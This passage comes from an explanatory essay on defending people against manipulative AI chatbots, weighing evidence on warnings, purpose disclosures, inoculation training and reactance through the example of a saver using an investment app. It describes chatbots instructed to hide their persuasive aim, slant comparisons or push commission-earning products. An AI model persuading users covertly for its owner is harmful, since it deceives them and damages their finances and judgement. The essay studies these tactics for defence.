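The wording of the warnings could explain much of the pattern. In both political experiments, the successful warnings gave people a reason to doubt what they were about to read. The American warning mentioned selective information, and the British card revealed that the chatbot had been instructed to conceal its aim. The conspiracy experiment gave no such reason. Its instructions stated the aim but also described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental", so participants could reasonably expect an impartial expert who thought they were wrong. In the shopping experiment, people learned which books the chatbot was promoting but may not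 have doubted what it said about the others.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't show which parts of the wording matter. The British disclosure described the chatbot's aim, method and secrecy together, so researchers can't separate their effects. People may have reacted mainly to the secrecy and might have accepted an open attempt to persuade them. Researchers could show people the American warning before a conversation about a conspiracy theory to test whether its wording can also weaken a debunking.

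Whether a persuader has accurate facts doesn't predict whether a warning will work. Facts did matter in the conspiracy experiment, where belief fell by only 3.8 points when Costello and colleagues told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning. But the British chatbot made about two checkable claims per message, nearly all of them accurate, and disclosing its intent still halved its effect. The shopping chatbot relied heavily on enthusiasm and faint praise, yet the warning did little against it. In the American experiments, the benefit of a warning did not vary detectably across topics or between factual and emotional appeals.

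The kind of belief may matter more. Accurate facts about a minimum wage can all favor one side, so it makes sense to discount them after learning that someone selected them to persuade. But many conspiracy theories depend on claims about particular events, which a single fact can undermine. In one reply about the Moon landings, the AI mentioned that a horizontal rod held out the top edge of the Apollo flag. The rod explains how the flag looked, regardless of why someone mentions it. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs than on political attitudes.

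Choosing a novel is different again, because readers may consider an appealing description reason enough to choose a book, even if they know that someone paid for the description. The stakes are also low, and in the older research people resisted less when the topic mattered less to them.

If this explanation is right, warnings would help people discount a slanted selection of facts while still accepting evidence that settles a question. But the four research teams used different models, wordings and participants, and none gave the same warning before both a political and a factual conversation. The kind of belief, the wording of the warning, or both could plausibly explain the different results.

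When the chatbot praises last year's returns, it is choosing what to show Ines, and a warning should lead her to ask what it left out. She can check the difference between a 0.2 percent fee and a 1.5 percent fee with arithmetic, and she should accept it from any source. None of these four studies tested a warning on a financial decision, so it remains a guess that she would treat the two claims differently.

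### What happens after the first warning

All four studies measured the effect of a warning after a single session. Ines may see the same notice every time she opens the app, and may eventually dismiss it without reading it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that a disclosure may lose its effect as users get used to it. Their results give some grounds for concern, since a fifth of the people who saw the intent disclosure failed to recall it correctly minutes later, even though a banner had repeated its main point throughout the chat.

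Repeated warnings might also help, because people who have read one many times may learn to look for omissions even when no notice appears. Salvi and colleagues expect shoppers may get better at detecting AI persuasion as they become familiar with it, but also suggest that repeated use could build trust and make a chatbot more persuasive. A single session can't show which effect is stronger.

It is unclear whether a warning still protects someone from a friendly reminder three days later, and the older research is little help. Only one of the experiments that Wood and Quinn could analyse measured opinions as late as two weeks afterwards, and they excluded that measurement because they had nothing to compare it with. Alerts that appear only beside suspect messages might lose their effect more slowly than a permanent banner.

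Warnings could also affect whether people talk to a chatbot in the first place. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to have at least two exchanges, and Orchinik and Rand required at least three. Outside an experiment, some people would close the app as soon as they read that it was trying to change their minds. That would protect them from a manipulative chatbot but also deprive them of any useful information it had.

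### Who writes the disclosure

Article 50 of the EU AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people, such as chatbots, to ensure that users know they are interacting with AI. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain, the rule doesn't prescribe a design for this notice, and telling users that a system is AI doesn't reveal its purpose. Ines's investment app could display such a notice without disclosing the commission and still comply with this particular rule.

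The British experiment tested the idea behind Article 50(1) with a more prominent label than many companies are likely to choose, and found no protection against persuasion. The rule may still be useful, because people may have other reasons for wanting to know that they are talking to a machine. The result might also be different where the machine is less obvious. Nearly everyone in the experiment recognised the chatbot without help, whereas someone scrolling through social media may not know who or what produced a post. Because the participants lived in the UK, the experiment tests how people react to such a label but can't measure the average effect across EU countries.

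Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see a better model in the EU's separate rules on political advertising, which require political ads to carry a label and name their sponsors. An advertiser that uses personal data to target people must also explain the main criteria and logic it used to select them. The rules don't cover AI chatbots, but lawmakers could similarly require a chatbot's owner to disclose the chatbot's persuasive goal and instructions alongside the notice that it is an AI.

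Such a duty would work only if owners told the truth. In the experiment, the card quoted the chatbot's actual instructions. A company writing its own card could describe the same chatbot as one that "helps you find the investment that suits you". Ines might then trust the chatbot more than if she had seen no card. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that purpose disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare the card with the chatbot's actual instructions.

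Even an accurate card may be incomplete. A company could disclose that its chatbot promotes the company's products but not that the chatbot is told to describe rival products briefly and without enthusiasm. The shopping experiment suggests that this omission would matter, since participants knew the chatbot was promoting certain books and still chose them more than half the time.

A general warning works even when the chatbot's owner is dishonest or refuses to cooperate, because a bank, a teacher or a consumer group can give it. Warnings about scams also have to come from someone other than the persuader, since a criminal wouldn't cooperate. In the American experiments, a general warning protected people about as well as one that specified which way the chatbot would try to persuade them. But Ines can't learn from it which fund the chatbot favours, and she may wrongly apply it to a chatbot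 with no hidden goal.

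## Does practising against weakened arguments build resistance?

A general warning can put Ines on her guard, but it doesn't prepare her for the chatbot's arguments. Inoculation tries to do both by letting her practise beforehand on a weakened argument and its refutation.

### How inoculation is meant to work

McGuire compared a belief that has never been questioned to a body raised in a germ-free room. It looks healthy, but the person who holds it has never had a reason to defend it or any practice in doing so. He therefore experimented with beliefs that nearly everyone accepted without thinking, such as that people should brush their teeth every day.

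Some participants read only arguments supporting the belief that people should brush their teeth. Others read weak arguments against it, along with refutations, and a third group received no preparation. When they all then read a strong attack on the belief, the people who had read the weak arguments and refutations kept more of their certainty than either of the other groups.

The theory explains this result in three steps. First, people realise that someone could shake a belief they had thought was safe. McGuire called this threat, and it gives them a reason to prepare. Second, they see an opposing argument and a reply to it, which gives them some material and an example of how to answer. Third, they think of further objections and replies on their own, including ones the training never mentioned. McGuire expected this counterarguing to take time, so he predicted that resistance would grow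 for a while after the training.

Suppose a consumer group gives Ines a leaflet. It starts with a threat, that many savers lose thousands to fees without noticing. It then quotes a seller's line, "The fee is less than a dollar a day", and replies that the fee grows with her savings and that the gap between the two funds is about $11,000 over twenty years. A forewarning would have given her the threat without the reply. Ines later realises for herself that almost any cost sounds small as a daily amount, and she can use that thought against other sellers too.

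### How strong the protection is and how long it lasts

Banas and Rains (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory*, combined the results of about fifty years of experiments. Inoculated people resisted a later attack better than unprepared people by 0.43 standard deviations. If resistance follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of inoculated people resist better than the average unprepared person. Inoculation also produced more resistance than arguments that only supported people's existing views, by 0.22 standard deviations.

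The 0.43 is only slightly larger than the 0.38 that Wood and Quinn found for warnings alone. The comparison is rough because the two reviews cover different experiments, but it suggests that adding refutations to a warning may modestly increase resistance.

The review supported one of the theory's most useful predictions. Training protected people about as well against arguments it had not mentioned as against those it had refuted. The review found less support for two other predictions. People who felt more threatened were not measurably more resistant, and resistance stayed level in the days after the training, rather than growing as predicted, then weakened after about two weeks.

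Ines's investment app will send her reminders for years, so she needs protection that lasts longer than two weeks. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises five experiments, with 11,759 participants, that followed people over time after inoculation against misinformation. Refreshing people's memory of the training extended its effect. This suggests that the protection fades partly because people forget what they learned, and that Ines would do better with a short refresher every month than with one long lesson.

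### Training against an argument or a technique

The leaflet about fees prepares Ines for a particular argument. A trainer could instead teach her to recognise a technique that persuaders use on many subjects, such as describing a large cost in small daily amounts. The trainer can demonstrate it with something harmless, like a gym membership, and needn't know what she will later hear about funds. Chun, Durbin and colleagues, in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources, but fails to neutralize misinformation*, call these two approaches fact-based and technique-based inoculation.

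Technique-based training is easier to deliver to many people. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes a campaign that ran 90-second videos as YouTube advertisements for about five cents a view. The videos showed weakened examples of emotional language, false dichotomies and scapegoating, and viewers became better at identifying manipulative content.

But honest people use many of the same techniques. A charity may truthfully say that a donation costs less than a dollar a day, and a doctor may describe a real danger in alarming terms. People therefore can't tell whether a message is true or its advice is good just by recognising a technique.

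*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 7,286 people. The researchers used headlines based on real news, some true and some false, and varied whether each one contained emotional manipulation. A training video helped people spot the manipulation but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones.

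People did become better at telling true headlines from false ones when the researchers combined the video with an accuracy prompt, which draws people's attention to whether something is true. They improved because they believed more of the true headlines. This is encouraging because it suggests that training can do more than make people suspicious. Any lesson about tricks could include a similar reminder, since Ines still needs to ask whether a message is correct after she notices that it is trying to frighten her.

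Chun and colleagues combined both kinds of inoculation in an experiment with 3,007 Americans. Half read how the tobacco industry had used "fake experts", people who appear knowledgeable but lack expertise in the subject, to dispute the risks of smoking. These participants then read that others had used the same tactic against the scientific consensus on climate change and on genetically modified food. The other half read about an airline.

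The training made people less likely to click on headlines that featured unreliable experts, but no more likely to click on those with reliable ones. It also made their beliefs about climate change more accurate, but not their beliefs about modified food. When participants read a full article that used the tactic, Chun and colleagues found no evidence that the training offset the damage to their beliefs, even though 92.8 percent could name the tactic at the end. Similarly, Ines could pass a quiz on sales tricks and still choose the expensive fund after a conversation that used them.

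### Better discernment or a stricter threshold?

Training can make people reject more manipulation either by helping them distinguish it from honest messages or only by making them more suspicious of all messages. *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News* explains how researchers can measure these two effects separately.

Suppose Ines reads 100 messages about investing, 50 manipulative and 50 honest. Before training, she rejects 30 of the manipulative messages and 10 of the honest ones. The table shows how those numbers would change if a course only made her stricter, and how they would change if it made her better at telling the two kinds apart.

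| | Manipulative messages rejected | Honest messages rejected | Correct judgements out of 100 | Discernment (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 70 | 1.1 |
| Stricter threshold | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 70 | 1.1 |
| Better discernment | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80 | 1.7 |

A researcher who counted only the manipulative messages would rate both courses equally, because each raises the trainee's score from 30 to 40. The courses differ in how they affect her judgement of honest messages. With the stricter threshold, she catches ten more manipulative messages but also rejects ten more honest ones, so she makes the same number of correct judgements as before.

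The last column gives d′, a standard measure of discernment. To calculate it, researchers convert each rejection rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, and subtract the position for honest messages from the position for manipulative ones. Before training, Ines rejects 60 percent of the manipulative messages, which corresponds to 0.25, and 20 percent of the honest ones, which corresponds to −0.84, so her d′ is about 1.1. The stricter threshold moves both positions up by the same amount, so d′ doesn't change.

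This distinction led to a dispute about whether inoculation works. *Helping people spot misinformation*, by the psychologist Tom Stafford, describes how Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed eight studies in 2023. The original researchers had mostly reported that trained people caught more false news. After also looking at how people judged true news, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that trained people had become more sceptical of news in general and no better at telling true from false. A year later, Hoes and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own data.

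Researchers who favour inoculation replied with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical or more credulous overall. On this evidence, training resembles the bottom row of the table.

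The number of participants makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it wouldn't correct any flaw the experiments shared. Stafford points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If their false items contained unusually obvious signs of manipulation, people could learn to recognise those signs without becoming much better at judging ordinary news. He has no evidence of such a flaw, and says the analysis moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works.

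In the headline studies by Pennycook and colleagues, both true and false headlines could be emotionally manipulative, so people couldn't use manipulation to tell which were true. In a test where the unreliable items are also the emotional ones, the same training could look like a general improvement in judgement. This difference in test items may explain some of the disagreement, although nobody has shown that it explains all of it.

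How people practise may matter too. Leder, Schellinger and Maertens (2024), in *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions*, found that adding exercises with feedback to game-based training improved discernment. A learner who rejects everything will be right every time if all the examples are manipulative, so feedback can show her that she is too suspicious only if some of them are honest.

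The large analysis makes it less likely that a course on manipulation would ruin Ines's trust in good advice. But the experiments asked people to judge news, so they don't rule this out. An honest recommendation to pay off a credit card may be much harder to tell from a sales pitch than a reliable headline is from a fake one.

### Using an AI as the trainer

A leaflet gives everyone the same arguments, but a chatbot can find out what a person believes, argue against it and make the person answer. In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot called MindFort to test whether such practice works better than reading or writing.

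The analysis covered 61 participants, who each completed four lessons, on binge drinking, dental hygiene, protecting nature, and exercise and mental health. In one lesson they read an essay supporting a true claim, in another they wrote refutations of four misconceptions, and in a third they talked to a chatbot named Forty. The remaining lesson gave them no training, for comparison. The researchers rotated the order so that each kind of training appeared with different topics.

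Forty began by appearing to believe a misconception, such as the idea that daily brushing harms tooth enamel. When participants disagreed, it asked them to explain why and look for evidence. It often withheld the answer so that they would practise finding it themselves. At the end of each lesson, participants read a persuasive five-paragraph essay that attacked the true claim and misused citations to support its errors.

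On a 15-point scale, the attack lowered people's certainty by an average of 0.5 points after they had talked to the chatbot Forty, 1.62 after writing, 1.8 after reading and 2.18 after no training. How strongly this supports the chatbot depends heavily on the analysis. Forty clearly beat no training in a direct comparison, but the four conditions did not differ reliably when tested together. Nor did any kind of training differ reliably from none in a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and topics.

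Those figures also leave out any change during the training. Szabó and colleagues found that, from the very beginning of a lesson to its end, certainty fell by an average of 0.54 points with the reading and 1.35 with the chatbot. That difference could also be due to chance, but it means that MindFort doesn't establish that talking to a chatbot is the better preparation. One participant reported losing a little confidence in a true belief, so even a weakened argument can persuade someone.

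*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* provides firmer evidence because it had many more participants and followed up with them. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,432 registered American voters shortly before the 2024 presidential election. GPT-4o produced material that refuted rumours about either voter fraud or inaccurate voter rolls. About nine in ten participants talked to a chatbot and the rest read an article. A comparison group received material on other election topics, in the same two formats. Everyone then read two real articles that promoted the rumours.

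Before the training, average agreement with the rumours was about 4.7 on a scale from 0 to 10. The training reduced it by 0.32 points compared with the other material. When the researchers contacted 4,385 of the voters again after the election, a difference of 0.20 points remained. These effects are small, but the second measurement followed a week or more of real campaigning and news, and few inoculation experiments can test people after that kind of exposure.

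The training also helped people who did not start on the desired side. Republicans' agreement with the rumours fell too, from about 7 out of 10. This matters for Ines, who has no settled view to protect about funds.

Agreement also fell for the rumours that a participant's training had not covered, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 after the election. Linegar and colleagues see this as a sign of broader resistance. But all of these rumours were false, so agreement could also have fallen because participants had become more sceptical of any claim of fraud, true or false. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would also have to ask about true reports of election problems. Participants had probably not become more distrustful of everything, because their confidence in the national election rose slightly after the training, although this increase was no longer detectable after the election.

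The article reduced belief in rumours about as well as the chatbot did, but so few people read it that the study could have missed a modest difference between the two. Still, a bank that wants to prepare its customers has little reason to build a chatbot before trying a page of text.

Conversations with an AI can weaken false beliefs, as Costello and colleagues found with conspiracy theories, but if the chatbot does too much of the reasoning, people may not learn to judge the next claim themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. They then judged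 new items alone.

With the chatbot's help, people's accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points, but they did not get better at judging items on their own. By the fourth week, their unaided accuracy just after using the chatbot was 15.3 points lower than after the first session. Nearly all of the decline came from people mistaking fake items for real ones.

The harm may be smaller than the headline figure suggests. People's accuracy at the start of a session, before they had used the chatbot that day, fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that some of the larger decline came from tiredness or short-term reliance on the chatbot. The experiment also had no group that judged the same kinds of items over four weeks without AI, so it can't show that the chatbot caused the decline. But repeated correction produced no measurable improvement.

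The conversations suggest that guiding questions might work better. People whose chatbot asked them tended to be better at spotting fakes before that day's help began, while those whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start tended to be worse. These are correlations from a small group, but they fit the idea behind both Forty and inoculation that people need to produce some of the replies themselves. If Ines asks an AI to check every recommendation for her, she may make better decisions that day and still be unprepared when she talks to the investment app alone.

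### Why a fresh argument each turn is a problem

In most of this research, participants judged headlines or read an article, so the persuader couldn't reply to their objections. Even when a chatbot did the training, as in MindFort and the election study, the attack was a fixed text. AI Watchdog, a project on alerts during chatbot conversations, also tried prebunking, but most evidence on inoculation comes from single attempts at persuasion.

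Training against particular arguments is harder to use in a conversation, because the chatbot can respond with new ones. Suppose it says that the expensive fund costs less than a dollar a day, and Ines gives the reply she learned from the leaflet, that the difference comes to about $11,000 over twenty years. An advertisement couldn't answer her, but the chatbot can say that her figure assumes the two funds will grow at the same rate, and that the expensive one grew faster last year. If she answers that one good year predicts little, it can bring up the fund managers' experience, and then how the fund might perform in a crash, so she needs four replies when the leaflet gave her one.

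A longer leaflet would help only up to a point. Its designer would have to predict most of the dozens of claims an AI can make in one conversation, and Ines would have to remember the replies while reading new messages. The chatbot can also drop any argument she answers well and focus on those she can't. A course that leads her to think she will have an answer to everything might backfire if she takes running out of replies as a sign that the chatbot is right, though this is a guess, since none of these experiments tested it.

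Banas and Rains found across many experiments that inoculation can protect people against arguments the training didn't cover, which is the best reason for optimism. If the training mainly motivates people to think of objections and makes this a habit, they may be able to resist a new argument. But those experiments typically presented the unfamiliar arguments in a prepared message. Thinking of one objection to such a message is easier than thinking of another after each of a dozen replies, when each reply answers the previous objection.

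Training people to recognise techniques doesn't require predicting the chatbot's arguments, but it depends on the chatbot using the techniques covered. The covert chatbot in Akbulut and colleagues' policy conversations seldom used manipulative tactics, so a lesson about fear and false urgency would have helped people little there. Learning to spot the selective use of true facts would be more relevant. Ines might read a short, accurate case for the expensive fund and try to name what it leaves out, then do the same with honest advice that leaves out nothing important. This would prepare her for facts she has never heard, because asking what is missing is useful whatever the chatbot says.

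Komissarov proposes a broader method, in which learners experience an AI's failures at first hand. In his courses, they use AI on low-stakes tasks, encounter invented facts or flattering agreement, and practise deciding whether to accept an answer, check it or take it to a human expert. He argues that being fooled in a safe setting teaches more than hearing that AI can be wrong. But his courses address AI that tends to please its user, and resisting an AI that works for a seller may require different practice. He also doubts that the short videos and games that work against misinformation will be enough for AI, but so far his only evidence for the longer method is informal observation of his own students.

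## When does telling people to resist make things worse?

Suppose Ines's bank writes to its customers: "You must never take investment advice from a chatbot! These systems can manipulate anyone, and only a fool would trust one with their savings. Stay alert at all times." The bank is right to be suspicious of the chatbot, but it orders Ines about, insults her, and frightens her without telling her what she could do about the danger. Any of these could lead her to ignore the letter, or even to trust the chatbot more.

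### A freedom, a threat and the urge to restore it

Jack Brehm's theory of reactance begins with the things people believe they are free to do, think or feel. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps. First, a person knows about a freedom and feels able to use it, as Ines does when she asks the app about funds. Second, something threatens or removes that freedom. The bank's letter is a threat, while blocking the app would remove the freedom. Third, this arouses reactance. Fourth, the person tries to restore the freedom.

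Doing the forbidden thing is the most direct way to restore a freedom, and it produces a boomerang effect. Ines could also react indirectly, by liking the chatbot more, thinking worse of the bank or encouraging a friend to try the app. The bank would miss these indirect reactions if it only counted how many customers stopped using chatbots.

Brehm thought that nobody could measure reactance directly, so for decades researchers inferred it from its supposed effects, which meant they could use it to explain any failed campaign. Dillard and Shen proposed a measure in 2005, as Reynolds-Tylus recounts in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (2019). They ran two experiments with messages about flossing and student drinking, some of which threatened people's freedom more than others. Participants rated how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message made them feel.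 They also wrote down their thoughts while reading, and research assistants counted the negative thoughts about the message.

Dillard and Shen then tested whether reactance is best described as anger alone, counterarguing alone, both with separate effects, or both combined in a single reaction. The single combined reaction fitted the data best, and anger and counterarguing contributed to it about equally. In 2013, Rains reached the same conclusion from 20 studies with 4,942 people.

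A message can annoy people for reasons other than a threat to their freedom, such as bad grammar, so researchers ask about the threat separately. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, measured it with statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me."

These measures help to distinguish reactance from ordinary disagreement, which the British intent disclosure seems to have prompted, since it added hardly any anger.

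### Who becomes the target of the reactance

Campaigners sometimes try to turn people's reactance against a manipulator. Rosenberg and colleagues describe Florida's "Truth" campaign, which made not smoking more appealing by portraying cigarettes as manipulative. The bank could likewise tell Ines that someone is secretly trying to steer her decision. But making her angry wouldn't improve her judgement, and she might reject the chatbot's good advice too.

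People can feel reactance towards machines. *Don't touch that dial* reports an experiment on how about 500 people reacted to a smart thermostat that changed the temperature. The wording of the thermostat's messages affected how angry people felt and how much they thought it threatened their freedom. They were also angrier when they got no clear reason for a change. A thermostat doesn't hold long, friendly conversations, so reactance to a chatbot may differ.

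The bank's letter gives Ines much more to react against than a polite chatbot does. Research on successive messages suggests that her irritation with the letter could even help the chatbot persuade her. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a "reactance decoy", in which people vent their irritation at one message and then resist the next one less. The letter could become a decoy if Ines takes out her anger on the bank and is then more receptive to the chatbot.

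By contrast, *The reactive spiral* (2024) reports preliminary signs that one irritating message makes people more sensitive to a later threat, even on an unrelated subject. In one comparison, the irritated group's intentions did not differ reliably from a calm group's, and the effect appeared only in an additional analysis of anger, perceived threat and attitudes. If the effect is real, the letter might make Ines less patient with the chatbot, but also with her brother when he raises the subject. Nobody has tested either effect with a bank's warning followed by a chatbot.

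### Commands, insults and reminders of choice

Researchers have mostly studied reactance by comparing forceful messages with gentler ones. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies and found that controlling language increased anger (r = 0.21) and negative thoughts (r = 0.17). Correlations (r) range from −1 to 1, and 0.21 means that wording accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in anger. Angrier people were less persuaded (r = −0.23), as were people with more negative thoughts (r = −0.18).

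If commands reduced persuasion only by making people angry, their effect would be the product of the two correlations, about −0.05, which is smaller than either one. This is a rough calculation, and commands may also do harm in other ways, but it suggests that a bossy tone alone seldom ruins good advice. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 health studies with 10,658 participants in total, and results varied widely between studies. In a news report on this analysis, *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, Petrova (2026) describes the link between reactance and persuasion as consistent but relatively weak.

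In the same analysis, the number of threatening features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted. So the bank can't fix its letter just by replacing "must" with "could" and deleting the exclamation mark. It also has to consider what the letter implies about the reader.

Telling people to resist can backfire when the message insults them. In an experiment that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, adolescents who saw anti-drug advertisements with lines such as "It's your health, your body, your brain" reported lower intentions to use cannabis than those who saw lines such as "Only complete idiots would do drugs." Making people feel guilty may also provoke them. *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (2021) found across eight studies that guilt appeals caused anger (r = 0.24).

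Pictures can make a message less persuasive. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) reports two experiments in which visual features of environmental messages, including whether a face looked angry or happy, affected how threatened people felt and how much the message persuaded them. A picture of an angry robot at the top of the bank's letter could undo some of the benefit of polite wording.

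A popular remedy is to remind people that the decision is theirs. In *Evocation of Freedom and Compliance* (Guéguen and Pascual, 2000), assistants asked people for money, sometimes adding "but you are free to accept or to refuse". With the extra words, more people gave and the average gift was larger.

Later evidence suggests that this technique may do little or nothing. Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, combined 52 experiments with 19,528 people and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. But they judged only seven studies to have a low risk of bias, and in those the effect was 0.11, with a plausible range from −0.18 to 0.40.

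Results are also mixed for similar reminders at the end of health messages. Reynolds-Tylus describes one study in which a reminder made a message about exercise seem less threatening, and another, on recycling, in which it helped only when the message was forceful. A third study, of radio advertisements for organ donation, found no benefit, perhaps because the reminder was shorter than ten words. Rosenberg and colleagues add that such reminders can backfire after a gentle message. These reminders are also used to get people to agree, so the chatbot could tell Ines that the choice is hers just before it recommends the expensive fund.

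Giving people a real choice may work better than telling them they have one. In an experiment by Shen, students read advice on preventing or detecting skin cancer. Some received one recommendation, such as applying sunscreen, while others received two to choose from, such as sunscreen or protective clothing. Those with two options felt less threatened and showed less reactance, especially when the wording was controlling. The bank could therefore suggest two ways to check a fund.

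### Fear and a step that works

The bank also wants customers to be afraid, which is not necessarily a mistake. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. Messages designed to frighten people shifted their attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations more than in comparison groups. Some theories predict that fear backfires when a message doesn't reassure people that they can protect themselves. The analysis found that such messages were less effective, but it did not find that they backfired.

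Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined two kinds of reassurance in frightening messages. A message can say that the recommended step works, for example that using a condom can prevent HIV infection, or that the reader is capable of taking the step, for example because it is easy. Across 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, frightening messages had an effect of 0.35 standard deviations when they said that the step worked and 0.18 when they did not. Telling people that they were capable made no measurable difference (0.29 with this reassurance and 0.31 without).

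The bank should therefore explain why comparing fees protects savers, and doesn't need to spend a paragraph assuring them they can do it. This advice is tentative, because most of the messages concerned health and many of the participants were students. The effects were also much smaller for some subjects, such as the environment (0.06). Researchers rarely varied the two kinds of reassurance separately, so much of the comparison is between studies that also differed in other ways.

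Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that frightening messages worked better when they recommended a one-time action than a repeated one. Ines will find it hard to follow the advice "Stay alert at all times" because she would have to be vigilant in every conversation with a chatbot that never tires. She would only have to compare the total fees once, before she buys.

### Feeling safe, and feeling too sure

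People may agree with a warning and still assume it applies only to others. Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) studied this problem in three experiments on advertisements, reported in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*. They taught participants to distinguish advertisements that used authority legitimately from those that did not, such as those presenting a fake expert. The training made the dishonest advertisements less persuasive and the honest ones more persuasive. In the second experiment, the benefit extended to new examples, lasted over time and appeared outside the laboratory.

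The third experiment addressed people's belief that they were too clever to be fooled. Participants judged a dishonest advertisement and then learned that its expert was a fake, so anyone who had found it convincing had been fooled. This demonstration produced the most resistance. Telling people that they were vulnerable was less effective because each participant could assume it applied only to others. The finding supports Komissarov's view that learners should experience an AI's failures for themselves.

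But these participants were judging advertisements, which are not interactive, and they had learned to look for a specific sign. A chatbot's recommendation contains no such sign of a hidden commission. The bank would also need to show Ines her mistake privately and without mocking her, or she might conclude that the bank, like her brother, thinks people who make such mistakes are fools.

Successful resistance carries its own risk, because it can make people more certain of their original opinion and therefore harder to persuade later. In four experiments published in 2002, Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty found this effect among people who believed they had resisted a strong attack. People who thought the attack was weak did not become more certain, even though the two groups had resisted about equally well.

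This is useful if Ines's original opinion was right. But suppose she thinks she should invest before paying off her credit card, and the chatbot correctly advises the opposite. If she rejects this advice after reading that AI can manipulate anyone, she may feel that she has resisted a powerful manipulator. That may make her more confident in a costly mistake and less willing to listen when her brother gives the same advice. The experiments didn't involve chatbots, but they give the bank another reason not to exaggerate the chatbot's power, besides the risk that people who expect to give in will agree in advance.

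Barely resisting may have the opposite effect. Tormala, Petty and Joshua Clarkson reported in 2006 that people who felt they had resisted poorly became less certain of their opinions, even though they had not changed them, and were then more vulnerable to another attempt to persuade them. Ines might refuse the expensive fund one evening but feel that her replies were weak. An observer would record a success, but she would be less sure of her decision when the chatbot reminded her about the fund the next morning.

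### When honesty adds pressure

Telling Ines about the commission should help her, but much depends on who tells her. *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), by Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain, reports six experiments on this. In a typical experiment, people chose between two gambles, one of which was plainly better. An adviser who would gain if they picked the worse one recommended it. When the adviser disclosed this interest, people trusted the advice less but were more likely to follow it.

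The researchers attribute this to social pressure. Once the adviser has admitted a conflict of interest, refusing the advice looks like an accusation of dishonesty. It also denies the adviser a reward that both now know about. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else, when the adviser didn't know that the other person had seen it, and when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

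In an earlier experiment, Cain, Loewenstein and Don Moore found that disclosure can also affect the adviser. People estimated the value of coins in jars with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. These advisers inflated their advice more when they had to disclose this incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the extra inflation.

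It is unclear how much of this applies to chatbots. Ines may not care whether she offends one. A clear conscience won't lead a chatbot with fixed instructions to exaggerate, though it might lead the company that writes those instructions to do so. The British disclosure of intent reduced persuasion, but it came from the researchers rather than the chatbot, so people may have felt less pressure to comply. The effect might be different if a friendly chatbot says, "I should be honest, we earn a commission on this one", or if a human salesperson joins the chat. It is safer for the bank to tell Ines about commissions before she opens the app and to suggest that she decide after closing it.

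### How common are boomerangs?

People who design warnings sometimes fear that any correction will strengthen the audience's false beliefs. Much of this fear comes from a 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. Some participants read a mock news article suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. When the article included a correction, conservatives were more likely to believe that Iraq had had the weapons.

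Larger studies have mostly failed to find a backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people. No correction reliably made people more wrong, even though the researchers had chosen divisive issues on which a backfire seemed likely. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found no backlash when they gave people unwelcome information about gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. Swire-Thompson and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that backfire effects are not robust and that fear of them should not stop people from correcting errors.

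A message can provoke reactance without backfiring, since a reader can be annoyed by it and still learn from it. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) examined messages about scientists' agreement on climate change. These messages may irritate conservatives, but the combined evidence did not show that they backfired.

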